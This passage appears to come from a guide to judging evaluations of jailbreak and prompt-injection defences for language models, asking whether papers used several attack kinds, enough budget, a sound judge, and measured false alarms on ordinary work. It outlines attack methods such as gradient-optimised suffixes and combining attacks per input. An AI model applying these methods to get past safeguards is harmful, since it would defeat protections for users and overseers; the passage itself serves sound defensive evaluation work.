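3. Did they try several kinds of attack? A reasonable minimum is a gradient attack if the weights are available, a search over text, and some attempts by people. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses only an attacking model that revises readable prompts, and sets optimised suffixes aside as unlike anything a user would send. An attacker doesn't have to resemble a user, so the result leaves resistance to suffixes open. Athalye and colleagues also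 advise taking the best attack for each input, not the best attack overall. If one attack breaks requests 1 to 5 out of ten and another breaks 4 to 8, each scores 50%, but an attacker with both can break 80%.

4. How large was the budget? Look for the number of queries, steps and restarts, and for a curve of success against effort. If the curve is still rising at the end, the test stopped too early. The attacking model matters as well: *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that defenders resisted less as it became stronger.

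5. Who judged the replies? In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 16.8% on Llama 3 8B and 40.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. A judge that assessed the content gave 17.2% and 18.4%, so the apparent difference between the models came from the judge. Attacks that optimise a score can also learn to exploit the scorer, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand.

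6. What does the defence cost ordinary users? *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations leave out false alarms, and that a defence which stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. PIGuard held out best among the filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.
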